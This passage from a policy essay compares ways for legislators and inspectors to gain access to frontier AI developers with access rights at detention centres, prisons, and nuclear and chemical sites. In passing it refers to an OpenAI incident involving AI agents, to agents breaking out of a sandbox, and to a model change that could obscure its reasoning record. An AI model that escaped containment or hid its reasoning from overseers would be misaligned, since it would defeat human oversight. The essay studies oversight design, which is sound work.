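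Promises about frontier developers are less specific. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has called for "constant oversight" of frontier models by government and independent experts, according to Hashim and Irwin. Blumenthal may matter more in the short term. He led the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations in 2023 and 2024, and if he returns to that post and the rules stay as they are, he could subpoena answers to his unanswered questions without a vote.

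The White House counsel has already written to Robert Garcia, the incoming chair of the House Oversight Committee, that investigations of the administration "may cross the line into blatant criminality". Rubin's column *Undaunted* (2026), which reports the letter, dismisses it as baseless. Companies have had longer to prepare. In May, the law firm Covington's *Today’s Press Release Could Be Tomorrow’s Subpoena* (2026) advised clients to prepare for Democratic chairs and to be careful with the requests they were already receiving.

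### Objections

The most serious objection is that legislators may leak what they learn. The Speech or Debate Clause, which makes subpoenas hard to block, also protects members who do this. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and put the rest in its record. The Supreme Court held the next year that nobody could prosecute him for it. If a member read out a developer's training method at a hearing, the company couldn't sue, and only the member's own chamber could punish them. Supporters of access can point out that the intelligence committees handle more dangerous secrets every week, and that an inquiry into who ignored a warning doesn't need model weights. This is a good answer for most of what legislators have asked for so far, but it doesn't address the risk that a member will reveal a secret because they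 think the public ought to know it.

Partisan use is also a reasonable concern. Axios' *Dems plan probes into companies, colleges that cooperated with Trump* (2026) reported in March that Senators Schiff, Blumenthal and Sheldon Whitehouse were among those planning these investigations. A committee chair could investigate the six companies that signed the White House accord because they cooperated, while citing safety as the reason. Under *Eastland*, a court would probably not examine the chair's real motive. A majority can also protect a company by declining to investigate it.

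But concern about AI agents has crossed party lines. On 3 August, Andy Ogles, the Republican chair of a subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, jointly asked OpenAI for a briefing, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). Hawley and Blumenthal wrote on the same day. Requiring both parties to agree to subpoenas of AI developers would prevent some abuse, but it would also let either party block an inquiry.

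Legislators are open to capture too. Haven (2026) argues in *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can't Repeat Congress's Tech Governance Failures* that both parties have a long record of giving in to the technology industry's money and its warnings about lost innovation. Sludge's *The Democrats' New AI Panel Is Led by Big Tech Allies* (2025) found that leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI were among the members with the closest ties to the industry, including millions of dollars in technology shares. This weakens the claim that legislators are less open to capture than regulators. But there are more of them, and a company that wins over one committee chair may still have to face another committee.

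Legislators' lack of technical skill matters less than people tend to assume. Blumenthal asked OpenAI whether it had assessed how "opaque recurrence", a technical change in its GPT-6 Astra model, would affect the record of the model's reasoning, so someone on or near his staff clearly understood the problem. Investigators don't need to understand a model to find out who saw a warning on 27 June and who let the tests continue. But they would struggle with the raw logs. Casar noted that METR and Redwood, which have far more expertise than any committee, had used AI to analyse the Hugging Face records and could not rule out errors.

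The last objection is that these inquiries burden developers. Between 3 August and 9 September OpenAI received separate demands from Ogles and Ramirez, Casar's group, Blumenthal and Hawley, while it was also answering 42 states and the European Commission. By mid-October the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed it too, Axios reported. Each inquiry takes up lawyers' time, and some also take up the time of the engineers who are fixing the problem. A company as rich as OpenAI can afford this, but the repeated questions waste everybody's time. Committees can cooperate, as the three House panels that shared Huang's interview did. A single select committee on AI would help more. Jeffries has declined to rule one out, but according to Lau and colleagues, incoming committee leaders have been lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions.

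### A technical office for Congress

As a compromise, staff with security clearances who answer to both parties could examine developers and report their findings to members. Congress has tried something close to this twice.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which existed from 1946 to 1977, drew members from both chambers of Congress. Its staff had security clearances, which is a good answer to the objection about leaks. The law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", so the committee didn't have to guess what to ask for. Over time, though, it became one of the strongest champions of the nuclear industry it oversaw, and a permanent AI committee could do the same.

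The Office of Technology Assessment is the better model. Starting in the 1970s, it gave Congress technical advice under a board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties. The board could issue subpoenas by majority vote, so neither party could use the power without at least one vote from the other. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995 but never repealed the law that created it, so new money would be enough to bring it back. Its last annual budget was only about $22 million, although AI specialists would cost more today.

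A revived office could read a developer's logs in the company's own building, under an agreement backed by the threat of a subpoena, and give members a report that leaves out trade secrets. The old law forbids it to run test facilities, so Congress would have to change the law or rely on CAISI and METR to test models. The office also couldn't order a developer to stop, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress can't give the power to execute laws to an official it can remove. If the office's staff found agents breaking out of a sandbox, they could warn members the same day, but members would have to persuade the executive branch to act.

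## Prisons and detention centres: whether a right of entry survives refusal

US law lets members of Congress enter federal immigration detention facilities without advance notice. Since June 2025, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has tried three times to require a week's notice. The lawsuit that followed is the best recent test of whether a written right of entry can be enforced when the agency in charge objects.

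### A clause in a budget

Congress wrote the clause after officials in 2018 repeatedly kept out of detention sites lawmakers who were trying to investigate the separation of migrant families, according to JURIST's *Federal judge again blocks limits on lawmakers’ ICE detention facility visits*. The clause, which lawyers call section 527, first appeared in the department's funding law for 2020, and Congress has renewed it every year since.

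Judge Jia Cobb quoted the relevant section of the appropriations act in full in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). The section bars the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) from using money appropriated "by this Act" to prevent a member of Congress from entering, for oversight, any facility "operated by or for" the department that holds immigrants. DHS also may not use that money to make temporary changes that alter what the visiting member sees. The section does not require members to give notice, though DHS may ask their staff for 24 hours' notice.

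In June 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency that runs the detention system, began to demand seven days' notice from members too. It also said the clause did not cover its field offices because staff there only processed people. Veronica Escobar, a Texas Democrat, had heard reports of abuse by guards and poor medical care at a detention centre in El Paso. On 8 July she asked to visit the next day. ICE refused by email, and refused again when she went anyway. Three other members were also refused entry to a field office in Virginia, although officials confirmed that it had a 12-hour holding area that people were not free to leave.

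Twelve House Democrats sued, led by Joe Neguse of Colorado.

| What the government did | What happened in court |
|---|---|
| June 2025: ICE demands seven days' notice and excludes field offices | 30 July: members sue. 17 December: Cobb suspends both policies |
| 8 January 2026: the DHS secretary, Kristi Noem, reissues the notice rule, to be paid for from a different law | 2 February: Cobb bars DHS from enforcing it against the members who sued, now thirteen, for 14 days |
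| 2 February: Noem issues the rule again while the annual funding has lapsed | 2 March: Cobb suspends the January rule and its February reissue |
| 2 March: the government appeals and asks to keep the rule in the meantime | 8 May: the appeals court refuses |

### The first ruling

The government argued that section 527 only restricts spending and gives nobody a right to visit. Cobb answered that an agency can do nothing without spending money, so barring it from spending money to keep members out amounts to requiring it to let them in. She held that making a member wait a week "prevents" entry, and that a field office where ICE holds people is a place of detention, whatever ICE calls it.

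The ruling came 161 days after ICE turned Escobar away, partly because a government shutdown had paused the case in the autumn. That is about three times as long as the Hugging Face episode, from the first warning signs inside OpenAI to the company's public admission. A developer that could delay an inspection for five months would have little to fear from it.

The government did not appeal. For the next three weeks members visited detention centres without notice, and without incident.

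### Money from another law

Cobb had noted in December that her conclusion might change if DHS could pay for the seven-day rule from another source. In July 2025, through the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Congress had given the department tens of billions of dollars outside its annual budget without attaching section 527 to the money. On 8 January Noem told staff to enforce the rule using only those funds.

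DHS did not announce the rule. Three Minnesota Democrats discovered it on 10 January, when officials at a federal building near Minneapolis refused them a tour and said that the new money was paying for the operation. According to Medill News Service's *lawmakers react to reinstated ice facility visitation restrictions* (2026), the department disclosed the rule in a court filing the same day.

In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (March 2026), Cobb agreed with the government that section 527 covers only funds from "this Act". The members had argued that it was a general ban on keeping them out. But another section of the same law restricts funds from "this or any other Act", and Congress could have closed the gap by using that wording in section 527. Cobb thought the members probably couldn't have sued if DHS had really paid for everything out of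 the other law.

DHS lost because it had used restricted money to write the rule. Noem's own office ran on the annual budget, which paid the salaries of the people who wrote it. The government replied that the clause restricting that money covered only activities that directly stopped a member at the door, not general overheads. Cobb relied on an older case about the California red-legged frog. Congress had barred the Interior Department from spending money on new listings of endangered species, and an appeals court held that the department couldn't even finish its paperwork on the frog, because that would use salaries and paper.

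The government also said it could reassign the costs to the other law afterwards, but Cobb found this unpersuasive, according to Bloomberg Government's *ICE Must Allow Lawmaker Surprise Visits at Detention Centers*. A former budget official had testified that separating the two laws' funds would be nearly impossible, and the department's witness gave almost no detail of how it would do so, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026). Federal law also requires agencies to spend money only on what Congress provided it for. The other law paid for things like detention space, recruitment and transport, and Cobb found nothing in it that would cover writing and running a visitor policy.

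Noem reissued the rule on 2 February, three days after the annual budget expired. Her lawyers argued that because the restricted money had run out, she must have been using unrestricted money. Cobb found that Noem's office had kept working on the promise of future funds. Congress supplied those funds on 3 February, with section 527 attached.

The members won, but each new version of the rule delayed them. When they went back to court in January, Cobb told them that they had to challenge the new rule in a new complaint, and she didn't block it until 23 days after the Minnesota members were refused entry. In March she declined to make DHS show her any future rule before using it. A court order against an AI developer would be more useful if it covered any conduct that kept the inspector out, so that the company couldn't escape it by rewriting its visitor policy.

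The case also left unsettled whether members may speak to detainees. ICE now forbids this unless its headquarters has approved the conversation and the detainee has signed a privacy release, which the member must send in before the visit. Escobar says she used to collect the signatures on the spot. Cobb declined to rule on the restriction because the members had barely argued the point. Section 527 wouldn't have helped them much, because it protects entering and observing but does not mention talking to anyone. A right with that wording would be of almost no use at an AI company, where there is little to see except people at desks.

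### Whether a legislator can sue

In a brief *Order* (2026) of 8 May, three judges of the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused to restore the notice rule during the appeal. Judge Neomi Rao agreed with the result but added a ten-page statement, most of it explaining why she thought the government would very probably win in the end.

Rao's reason was standing, the requirement that a person who sues must have suffered an injury of their own. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) the Supreme Court held that six members of Congress couldn't challenge a law letting the president cancel items of spending, because any loss of legislative power fell on Congress as a whole. Cobb had distinguished that case by comparing the members to people who request government records under the Freedom of Information Act, who can sue only after an agency refuses their request. Rao replied that section 527 admits members only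 for oversight, that oversight belongs to Congress as a body, and that Congress can't give each member a share of it by statute.

Rao also doubted that the clause created a personal right, since it provides "no affirmative authority for members to visit facilities". Congress could fix that by rewriting the clause. Her main objection is harder to overcome, because it would apply however clearly Congress wrote the right. Cobb's best answer was the practical point that, without a lawsuit, the members would have to persuade a majority to pass the clause again. Their lawyers told her that "Congress does not have to act twice for its statutes to be enforceable".

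Rao still voted against the government because it hadn't shown that surprise visits did any harm beyond inconvenience. The government cited one security incident, in which the mayor of Newark got into a secure area, but section 527 doesn't stop ICE from excluding a mayor. The government also accuses LaMonica McIver, a congresswoman from New Jersey, of obstructing the mayor's arrest. Legislators who get into a struggle at the gate risk prosecution even if they have a right to enter.

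ICE now concedes on its website that members of Congress may visit its offices, holding rooms and detention centres without notice, Law & Crime reported. Visiting unannounced probably makes a considerable difference to what they see. Women at one centre told Escobar in November 2025, while the notice rule still applied, that ICE had spent the days before her visit cleaning up, according to Roll Call's *lawmakers stress need for immigration site visits without delays* (2026). *Democrats in Congress say ICE lockup conditions are worsening* (Birenbaum, 2026) reports that Escobar and Joaquin Castro, another Texas Democrat, said in August 2026 that they had found numerous problems on their visits, which immigration officials denied.

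Cobb has paused the rest of the case until the appeal ends. The Justice Department wants the appeals court to throw out the suit on the ground that the members can't sue, and the court scheduled argument for 3 November before a panel that includes only one of the judges from May, according to The Dispute Index's *Neguse v. ICE* (2026). If the new panel agrees with Rao, section 527 will remain law, but the members will have no way to enforce it themselves.

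### Copying the clause for AI

Copying section 527 into a law on AI would not give legislators access to private companies. The clause restricts how a government department may use its budget, and OpenAI doesn't need an appropriation from Congress to refuse entry. A similar clause in the Commerce Department's budget could stop officials from barring members of Congress from CAISI's testing rooms, but CAISI sees only what developers show it.

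Section 527 covers some private buildings, because companies run many detention centres for the department and the words "operated by or for" include them. Congress could perhaps use the same phrase to cover a data centre that a company operates for the Pentagon. It could also require any company that sells AI to the government to admit visitors. A developer could avoid that duty by giving up the contract, and Anthropic has already shown that it will lose Pentagon business rather than accept terms it dislikes.

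The members' legal route wouldn't work against an AI developer either. Section 527 doesn't authorise anyone to sue, so the members relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge the actions of federal agencies but not those of private companies. A law on AI developers would have to order the company itself to admit the inspector and specify who can sue if it refuses.

### State inspectors at a private company's door

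Washington State has tried to give its inspectors a right to enter a private company's building. GEO Group, one of the largest private prison companies, runs an immigration detention centre in Tacoma for ICE. In 2023 the state legislature set standards for privately run detention centres, of which Tacoma's was the only one, and required the health department to inspect without notice. GEO turned the health inspectors away and sued the governor, Jay Inslee.

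GEO's argument in *GEO Group v. Inslee* rested mainly on the Constitution, not on conditions for detainees. A state can't regulate the federal government, or single out its contractors for worse treatment than comparable businesses. In March 2024 a federal judge blocked much of the law, including the health inspections, after comparing the Tacoma centre with state prisons, which the new standards didn't cover. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set that order aside in August 2025. It held that immigration detention is civil, so the fair comparison was with places where the state holds people for reasons other than crime, such as psychiatric treatment. It sent the case back to the judge more than two years after the law was passed.

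A more modest California law, passed in 2017, told the state's attorney general to review conditions at immigration detention centres in the state. The federal government sued, but in 2019 the Ninth Circuit let almost all of the reviews go ahead. It objected only to a review of how federal officers had arrested and transferred people, which no other detention facility in the state faced. The attorney general's staff have since made many visits and published their findings.

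A frontier developer with federal contracts could use GEO's argument against the safety auditors whom Californian lawmakers want to station inside AI companies. The argument would probably fail if the state applied the same rule to every large developer. It would have a better chance if auditors asked to examine a model that the company had built for the military. State legislators who want auditors to gain access quickly should exempt such models, because a company can delay an inspection by raising a constitutional question in court.

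### The UN's inspectors

The most carefully worded right to enter places of detention is in the Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture, a treaty the UN General Assembly adopted in 2002. The United States has not joined it. Countries that have joined must admit a UN body, the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture, and set up their own inspectors with similar rights.

Article 14 covers most of what section 527 leaves out. The UN's inspectors can go to any place of detention and see information on the treatment of the people held there. They choose which places to visit and whom to interview, and they can hold the interviews in private. A government can object to a visit only on urgent and compelling grounds of national defence, public safety, natural disaster or serious disorder in the place itself. A declared state of emergency isn't enough reason to object, and an objection can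 only delay the visit to that place. Article 15 forbids officials to punish anyone for talking to the inspectors.

This would be a good model for an AI law. A developer with a fire in one building, or an intruder in its network, could ask an inspector to wait for a day, but it couldn't cite a general need for security to keep the inspector out of everything. Protection from reprisals would also encourage people to talk, since one of the employees OpenAI dismissed in October said they had lost their jobs for putting safety first.

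The subcommittee's weakness is enforcement, because it can't fine anyone or ask a judge for an order. If a government obstructs a visit, the subcommittee can suspend it and say so publicly, and a related UN committee can publish what the inspectors found. The subcommittee had suspended visits to Azerbaijan in 2014, Ukraine in 2016 and Rwanda in 2017 before it went to Australia in October 2022. The Australian government had ratified the treaty, but the states run most of the country's prisons. New South Wales refused the inspectors entry, and Queensland kept them out of mental health wards. The inspectors left early and ended the visit for good the following February.

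Azerbaijan and Ukraine both let the subcommittee return and finish within a year, but Rwanda and Australia never did. Publicity thus restored access in half of these cases, so it helps but is unreliable. An embedded evaluator working under Amodei's terms can likewise tell the public that Anthropic has refused access but can't make the company grant it. Australia's experience also suggests that a treaty on inspecting AI developers would need supporting domestic laws in every place where the developers work.

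### Surprise visits in England and Wales

The prisons inspectorate for England and Wales relies on surprise, so most of its full inspections are unannounced. It normally carries out a full inspection of every adult prison at least once every five years. Inspectors carry keys, so they don't have to wait for an escort to unlock doors. They survey a sample of prisoners, speak to people in private and read the records, then score the prison on safety, respect, purposeful activity and preparation for release.

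The Prison Act 1952 requires the Chief Inspector to inspect prisons and report to the minister, but gives no express power to enter them. A 2017 bill would have added powers of entry and access to documents, but it fell when Parliament dissolved for an election. The 1952 Act does allow the volunteers on each prison's Independent Monitoring Board to enter at any time, and gives them free access to every part of the prison and every prisoner.

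Professional prison inspectors get in even without explicit powers because the government that sends them also controls the prisons. A governor who refused them would have to explain the refusal to the minister. Sam Altman has no superior in government who could order him to admit inspectors, so a law on private developers needs to spell out the inspectors' powers.

The inspectorate can't fine a prison, close it or order changes either. Since 2017 the Chief Inspector has been able to send the minister an "urgent notification" about a prison with serious failings, and the minister has promised to publish a plan in reply within 28 days. In August 2018 inspectors sent one about Birmingham prison, which the security company G4S was running under contract, after finding widespread violence and drug use. The government took over the prison within days. It could do so because it had a contract to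 enforce, but a minister who received an equally alarming report about a frontier developer would need a statutory power to act on it.

The equivalent of the inspectors' keys at an AI company is a working account on the company's systems. An inspector who arrives unannounced and then waits three days for an account has in effect given three days' notice. If the account already exists, the inspector can read logs from a government office without the company knowing which day to prepare for. Surprise also matters because a company with a week's warning can delete old logs under its usual retention policy or tell staff what not to write down.

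### Who waits while the lawyers argue

No court has yet given a final judgment that section 527 entitles members to enter, and every surprise visit since December 2025 has depended on temporary orders. Before Cobb made the first of these, members had to wait outside while the case went on. Since then, DHS has had to admit them while it appeals, except during the weeks in January when it relied on the other funding. So far, access has depended more on which side must wait during the litigation than on the final ruling, which may still go against the members.

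A developer would have a stronger case than DHS had for making an inspector wait. The government lost in May because it couldn't describe any specific harm from a visit without notice. A company could easily point to the loss of a trade secret, such as a training method, and American courts often accept that such a loss can't be undone. The law could give the judge an option between full entry and none. For example, the inspector could go in at once and watch the company copy its logs into sealed storage, but not read them until the court ruled. That would protect the company's secrets for those few weeks and prevent it from changing the evidence.

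A regulator that sued a developer would avoid Rao's objection, because the government can enforce its own laws in court. Individual legislators probably wouldn't, since her reasoning depends on whose power they are using, not on whom they are suing. A committee is safer, as the D.C. Circuit held in 2020 that a House committee could sue to enforce its subpoena because the House had given it that power. But a regulator may not want to sue a company the president likes, and a committee can sue only if a majority wants to. Congress could also let a licensed verifier sue in its own name when a developer turns it away, as people can under the Freedom of Information Act when an agency refuses their request.

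## Nuclear and chemical sites: inspecting secrets without spreading them

Nuclear inspectors have been placing seals on equipment and materials for decades, often at sites with information that would help someone build a bomb. Most of them work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not making them. The IAEA is the obvious example for a developer who wants proof that outsiders can examine something dangerous without leaking its secrets. It has a fairly good record of protecting secrets but a poor record of gaining access when a government refuses.

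### Counting uranium

Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Most agreements follow INFCIRC/153, the model in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). The government declares its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it. Inspectors compare the accounts with the plant's records, weigh and measure the material themselves, and leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone moved it between visits. For each area, they calculate the amount of material unaccounted for, with a margin of error.

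In these routine inspections, inspectors can see only a plant's records and the points within it that the government has agreed to in advance. They can spend at most one sixth of a person's working year at a typical reactor. The government can send an escort, reject an inspector without giving a reason, and require inspectors to read its most sensitive designs on its own premises.

If the agency thinks a government's information is inadequate, it can ask for a special inspection of other places. It must first consult the government and get its agreement. If the government refuses, the agency's board of 35 countries can decide that the inspection is essential and urgent and require the government to allow it without delay. The agency has hardly ever used this power. It carried out special inspections in Romania in 1992, but at the Romanian government's invitation.

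After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a research centre they visited regularly. They had been checking the material Iraq declared, and all of it was accounted for. The International Atomic Energy Agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), which countries can choose to accept. It covers more of the nuclear industry, including workshops that never handle uranium, and lets inspectors look for undeclared nuclear material and activities. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* sets out how much notice inspectors must give before a visit.

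| Type of inspection | Where inspectors can go | Notice | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Agreed points in declared plants, and the records | 24 hours or a week, depending on the material; some visits unannounced | Covers only what the government declared |
| Special | Other places and information | As soon as possible after consultation | Needs the government's agreement |
| Under the Additional Protocol | Declared sites and other locations the agency specifies | 24 hours, or two hours for some visits to declared sites | The country must have accepted the protocol |

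The agency also moved up the deadline for governments to tell it about a new plant. The old deadline was normally 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The newer rule, modified Code 3.1, requires design information as soon as the government decides to build. An AI law that applies only when a company releases a model is closer to the old rule, while a duty to tell the regulator about a large training run before it starts would be closer to the new one.

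### Managed access

Under the Additional Protocol, a government can restrict what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets or information that would help someone else build a weapon, an arrangement called managed access. The restrictions must still allow inspectors to reach a credible conclusion. If the government can't let them into a place, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them some other way.

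The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, gives the best practical examples of how to protect secrets during an inspection. A site can put away papers, log off computers and cover sensitive equipment. It can ask inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all. It can also limit chemical analysis to checking for banned or controlled chemicals. Inspectors' instruments can compare a sample with a library of those chemicals and show only the matches, so they don't reveal a company's own recipe.

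At some commercial enrichment plants, which use centrifuges to concentrate the type of uranium needed for reactors and bombs, the operator has up to two hours to let inspectors into the centrifuge halls. In that time the operator can hide the sensitive parts, but can't rebuild the pipework to conceal that a hall had been making bomb material.

From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a way to confirm that a sealed container held plutonium from a weapon without revealing the weapon's design, but it never went into use. A detector measured the radiation, a computer in a closed box compared the result with agreed thresholds, and a green or red light showed whether the container had passed. American laboratories demonstrated a system like this to Russian visitors in 2000. The hard part was getting both sides to trust the equipment. Inspectors might suspect that a box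 built by the host country always showed green, and the host might suspect that a box built by the inspectors was recording the measurements.

AI inspectors would have the same problem with a program that searched a developer's logs and reported only whether any agent had contacted an outside server in May. The problem seems easier to solve for software, because both sides could read the program's code before running it. But they would still have to agree that the logs were complete.

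Managed access also depends on inspectors limiting what they try to find out, because a sample that can prove a plant isn't making nerve gas can also reveal a lot about what the plant does make. Before the Senate approved the chemical treaty, Kathleen Bailey of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told senators that her colleagues had taken soil and water from near rocket fuel plants and worked out how the fuel was made.

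### Where secrets have leaked

The most damaging known leak of centrifuge technology came from Abdul Qadeer Khan, an employee of a Dutch subcontractor, who took designs home to Pakistan in the 1970s and later sold the technology to other countries. No IAEA inspector is publicly known to have done anything comparable.

Inspectors outside the IAEA have a worse record. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had placed agents and eavesdropping equipment on the separate UN teams that were looking for Iraq's weapons. Iraq had been accusing inspectors of spying for years, and the accusation turned out to have some basis. Anthropic or OpenAI could reasonably want a law that bars inspectors from working for an intelligence agency.

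Even at the IAEA, written reports reach people they shouldn't. On 13 November 2026 the agency sent its member states a confidential report on Iran, and both the Associated Press and Reuters had seen it that day. Such reports discuss the size and location of uranium stocks, though they don't contain centrifuge designs. The main risk in AI inspection may similarly be that a report goes to too many people, even when the inspector who wrote it was careful on the premises.

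### North Korea, 1993

In 1992, North Korea let inspectors in and declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. Tests on dust that inspectors wiped from equipment in the plant indicated that operators had separated plutonium several times. American satellite photographs showed two places where they seemed to have hidden the waste, which might have revealed how much plutonium they had separated.

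The agency asked for a special inspection of both sites on 9 February 1993. North Korea refused, saying they were military. The board insisted, and on 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council, which asked the country to reconsider. In 1994 North Korea removed the reactor's fuel before inspectors could take the measurements that would have shown how much plutonium the reactor had made.

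Later that year North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze the plants. Inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze, but the special inspection was put off indefinitely. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency now depends mostly on satellite images. In June 2025 its director general, Rafael Grossi, could say only that the reactor was probably running and that plutonium separation had probably resumed (UN News, 2025).

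The dust was valuable because North Korea hadn't chosen to hand it over. Researchers likewise found the edits on the German wiki without asking OpenAI for anything. But the dust could only prove that the declaration was false. To find out how much plutonium there was, the inspectors needed access.

### Iran, 2021 to 2026

Iran accepted much closer monitoring under the 2015 nuclear deal. President Trump left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to drop its commitments a year later. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the early-notice rule. Cameras in its centrifuge workshops kept running for a while, but Iran never gave the recordings to the IAEA. In June 2022 it had the deal's monitoring equipment removed. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concluded that the agency would never be able to restore its knowledge of how many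 centrifuges Iran had made.

In 2023 Iran barred about a third of the International Atomic Energy Agency's most experienced inspectors in the country. The agency's standard safeguards agreement allows this. The EU's rules on outside experts are better, because a developer has to give reasons for objecting to an expert and the Commission decides whether to accept them.

Ordinary inspections continued at the enrichment plants and were still very useful. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* noted that in May 2025 the agency could report no credible indications of a continuing secret weapons programme. The agency had also concluded that three undeclared sites belonged to a programme that lasted until the early 2000s.

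On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to see it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning. The United States joined the attack on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their own safety, and on 2 July Iran suspended cooperation by law. Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo that September on how to resume inspections. Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the board passed another resolution against the country. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026.

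The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) listed what the agency could no longer check. The table also shows the agency's position in November.

| Subject | Last checked | What the agency knew by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bushehr nuclear power plant | September 2026 | Still open to inspectors |
| Uranium enriched up to 60 percent | June 2025 | Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg when the bombing began; amount and location now unknown |
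| Fordow enrichment plant | 10 June 2025 | Satellite pictures suggest severe damage; condition inside unknown |
| Workshops making centrifuge parts | February 2021 | Number of centrifuges unknown |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Never | Exact location unknown, and whether it holds any uranium |

The 440.9 kg of enriched uranium matters most, because it would be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month. Satellite images showed vehicles moving regularly around the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of it, but not what the vehicles were carrying.

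The agency's only real sanction is to report a country to the Security Council, and the board took until 9 September 2026 to report Iran again, by a vote of 23 to 3. New sanctions were unlikely because Russia and China can veto them, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Reporting Iran had more effect in 2006, when the council ordered it to cooperate and then imposed sanctions over several years, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Even then, Iran didn't comply until it got a deal.

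Iran's ambassador told the board that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". The agency says it has no technical reason to stay away. By November Iran was instead saying that it couldn't discuss monitoring while President Trump was threatening to attack again. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported that Iran was also worried about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and wanted the agency to keep what it learned confidential. No inspected party is likely to have a stronger reason for refusing, since the sites that inspectors had visited were later bombed. But that doesn't justify withholding the location of the uranium, which the agreement requires Iran to report even in wartime.

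On 19 November, with Iran's bombed nuclear sites still closed to inspectors, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). The new enrichment plant at Isfahan was also still closed to inspectors, and the IAEA was "increasingly concerned" about it (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

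An AI developer is in a much weaker position than Iran, because a judge can fine it and send marshals to its offices. But a gap in its records would be just as hard to repair. Iran's recordings were useless to the agency because Iran held the only copy. A law on AI could require developers to send a copy of their logs to a third party as the logs are created, encrypted if necessary, so that the evidence would survive even if a developer later refused an inspector and lost its own copy.

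### Inspectors who live at the plant

American nuclear power plants are a better model for AI companies than Iran is, because their operators are private companies subject to American courts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at the plants under an unusually specific regulation, 10 CFR 50.70. The operator must provide a rent-free office with heating, lighting and cleaning. The office must have room for a full-time inspector and a part-time secretary, and nobody outside should be able to see or overhear what goes on inside. The regulation suggests 250 square feet.

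Inspectors must get "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees" once they have shown identification and followed the rules on security and radiation. Staff at a power reactor may not tell others there that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. Companies that offer evaluators "employee-like" access could adopt both rules now.

Nuclear operators put up with inspection because they need a licence to run their plants. In 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control room staff had been sleeping on duty. The plant stayed shut for about two years, and losing electricity sales for that long hurts a power company more than almost any fine.

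Inspectors stationed at a site can still miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a lining less than a centimetre thick. Resident inspectors had worked at the plant throughout the years it took for the damage to develop. The NRC had also let the plant postpone an inspection that would have found the hole sooner. Any officials placed inside AI companies will need outsiders who ask them hard questions.

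### Chemical companies that say no

The United States already has a law on how international inspectors get into private American companies, the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. Its procedure is careful, perhaps too careful. The government must first ask the company for consent, which the company can refuse for any reason or none. If the company refuses a routine inspection, the government applies for an administrative warrant and has to show that the treaty covers the plant and that the plant was chosen fairly, for example at random.

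Another country can also demand a challenge inspection if it suspects cheating. If the company refuses, the government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause. The president can block an inspection on national security grounds. No country has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well this would work.

Anyone who wilfully obstructs an authorised inspection faces a civil penalty of up to $25,000, and each day counts separately. Knowingly breaking the law can also lead to up to a year in prison. Under the equivalent law for IAEA visits, the government must also start by giving the owner written notice, according to the text on the legal website Counsel Stack.

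The protections for secrets are better than the penalties. Confidential business information that a company hands over is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, and an official who wilfully discloses it can go to prison for up to five years. Samples can't leave the country for analysis. Staff of the environmental and workplace safety agencies can't accompany the inspectors, which keeps a treaty visit from becoming a search for unrelated violations.

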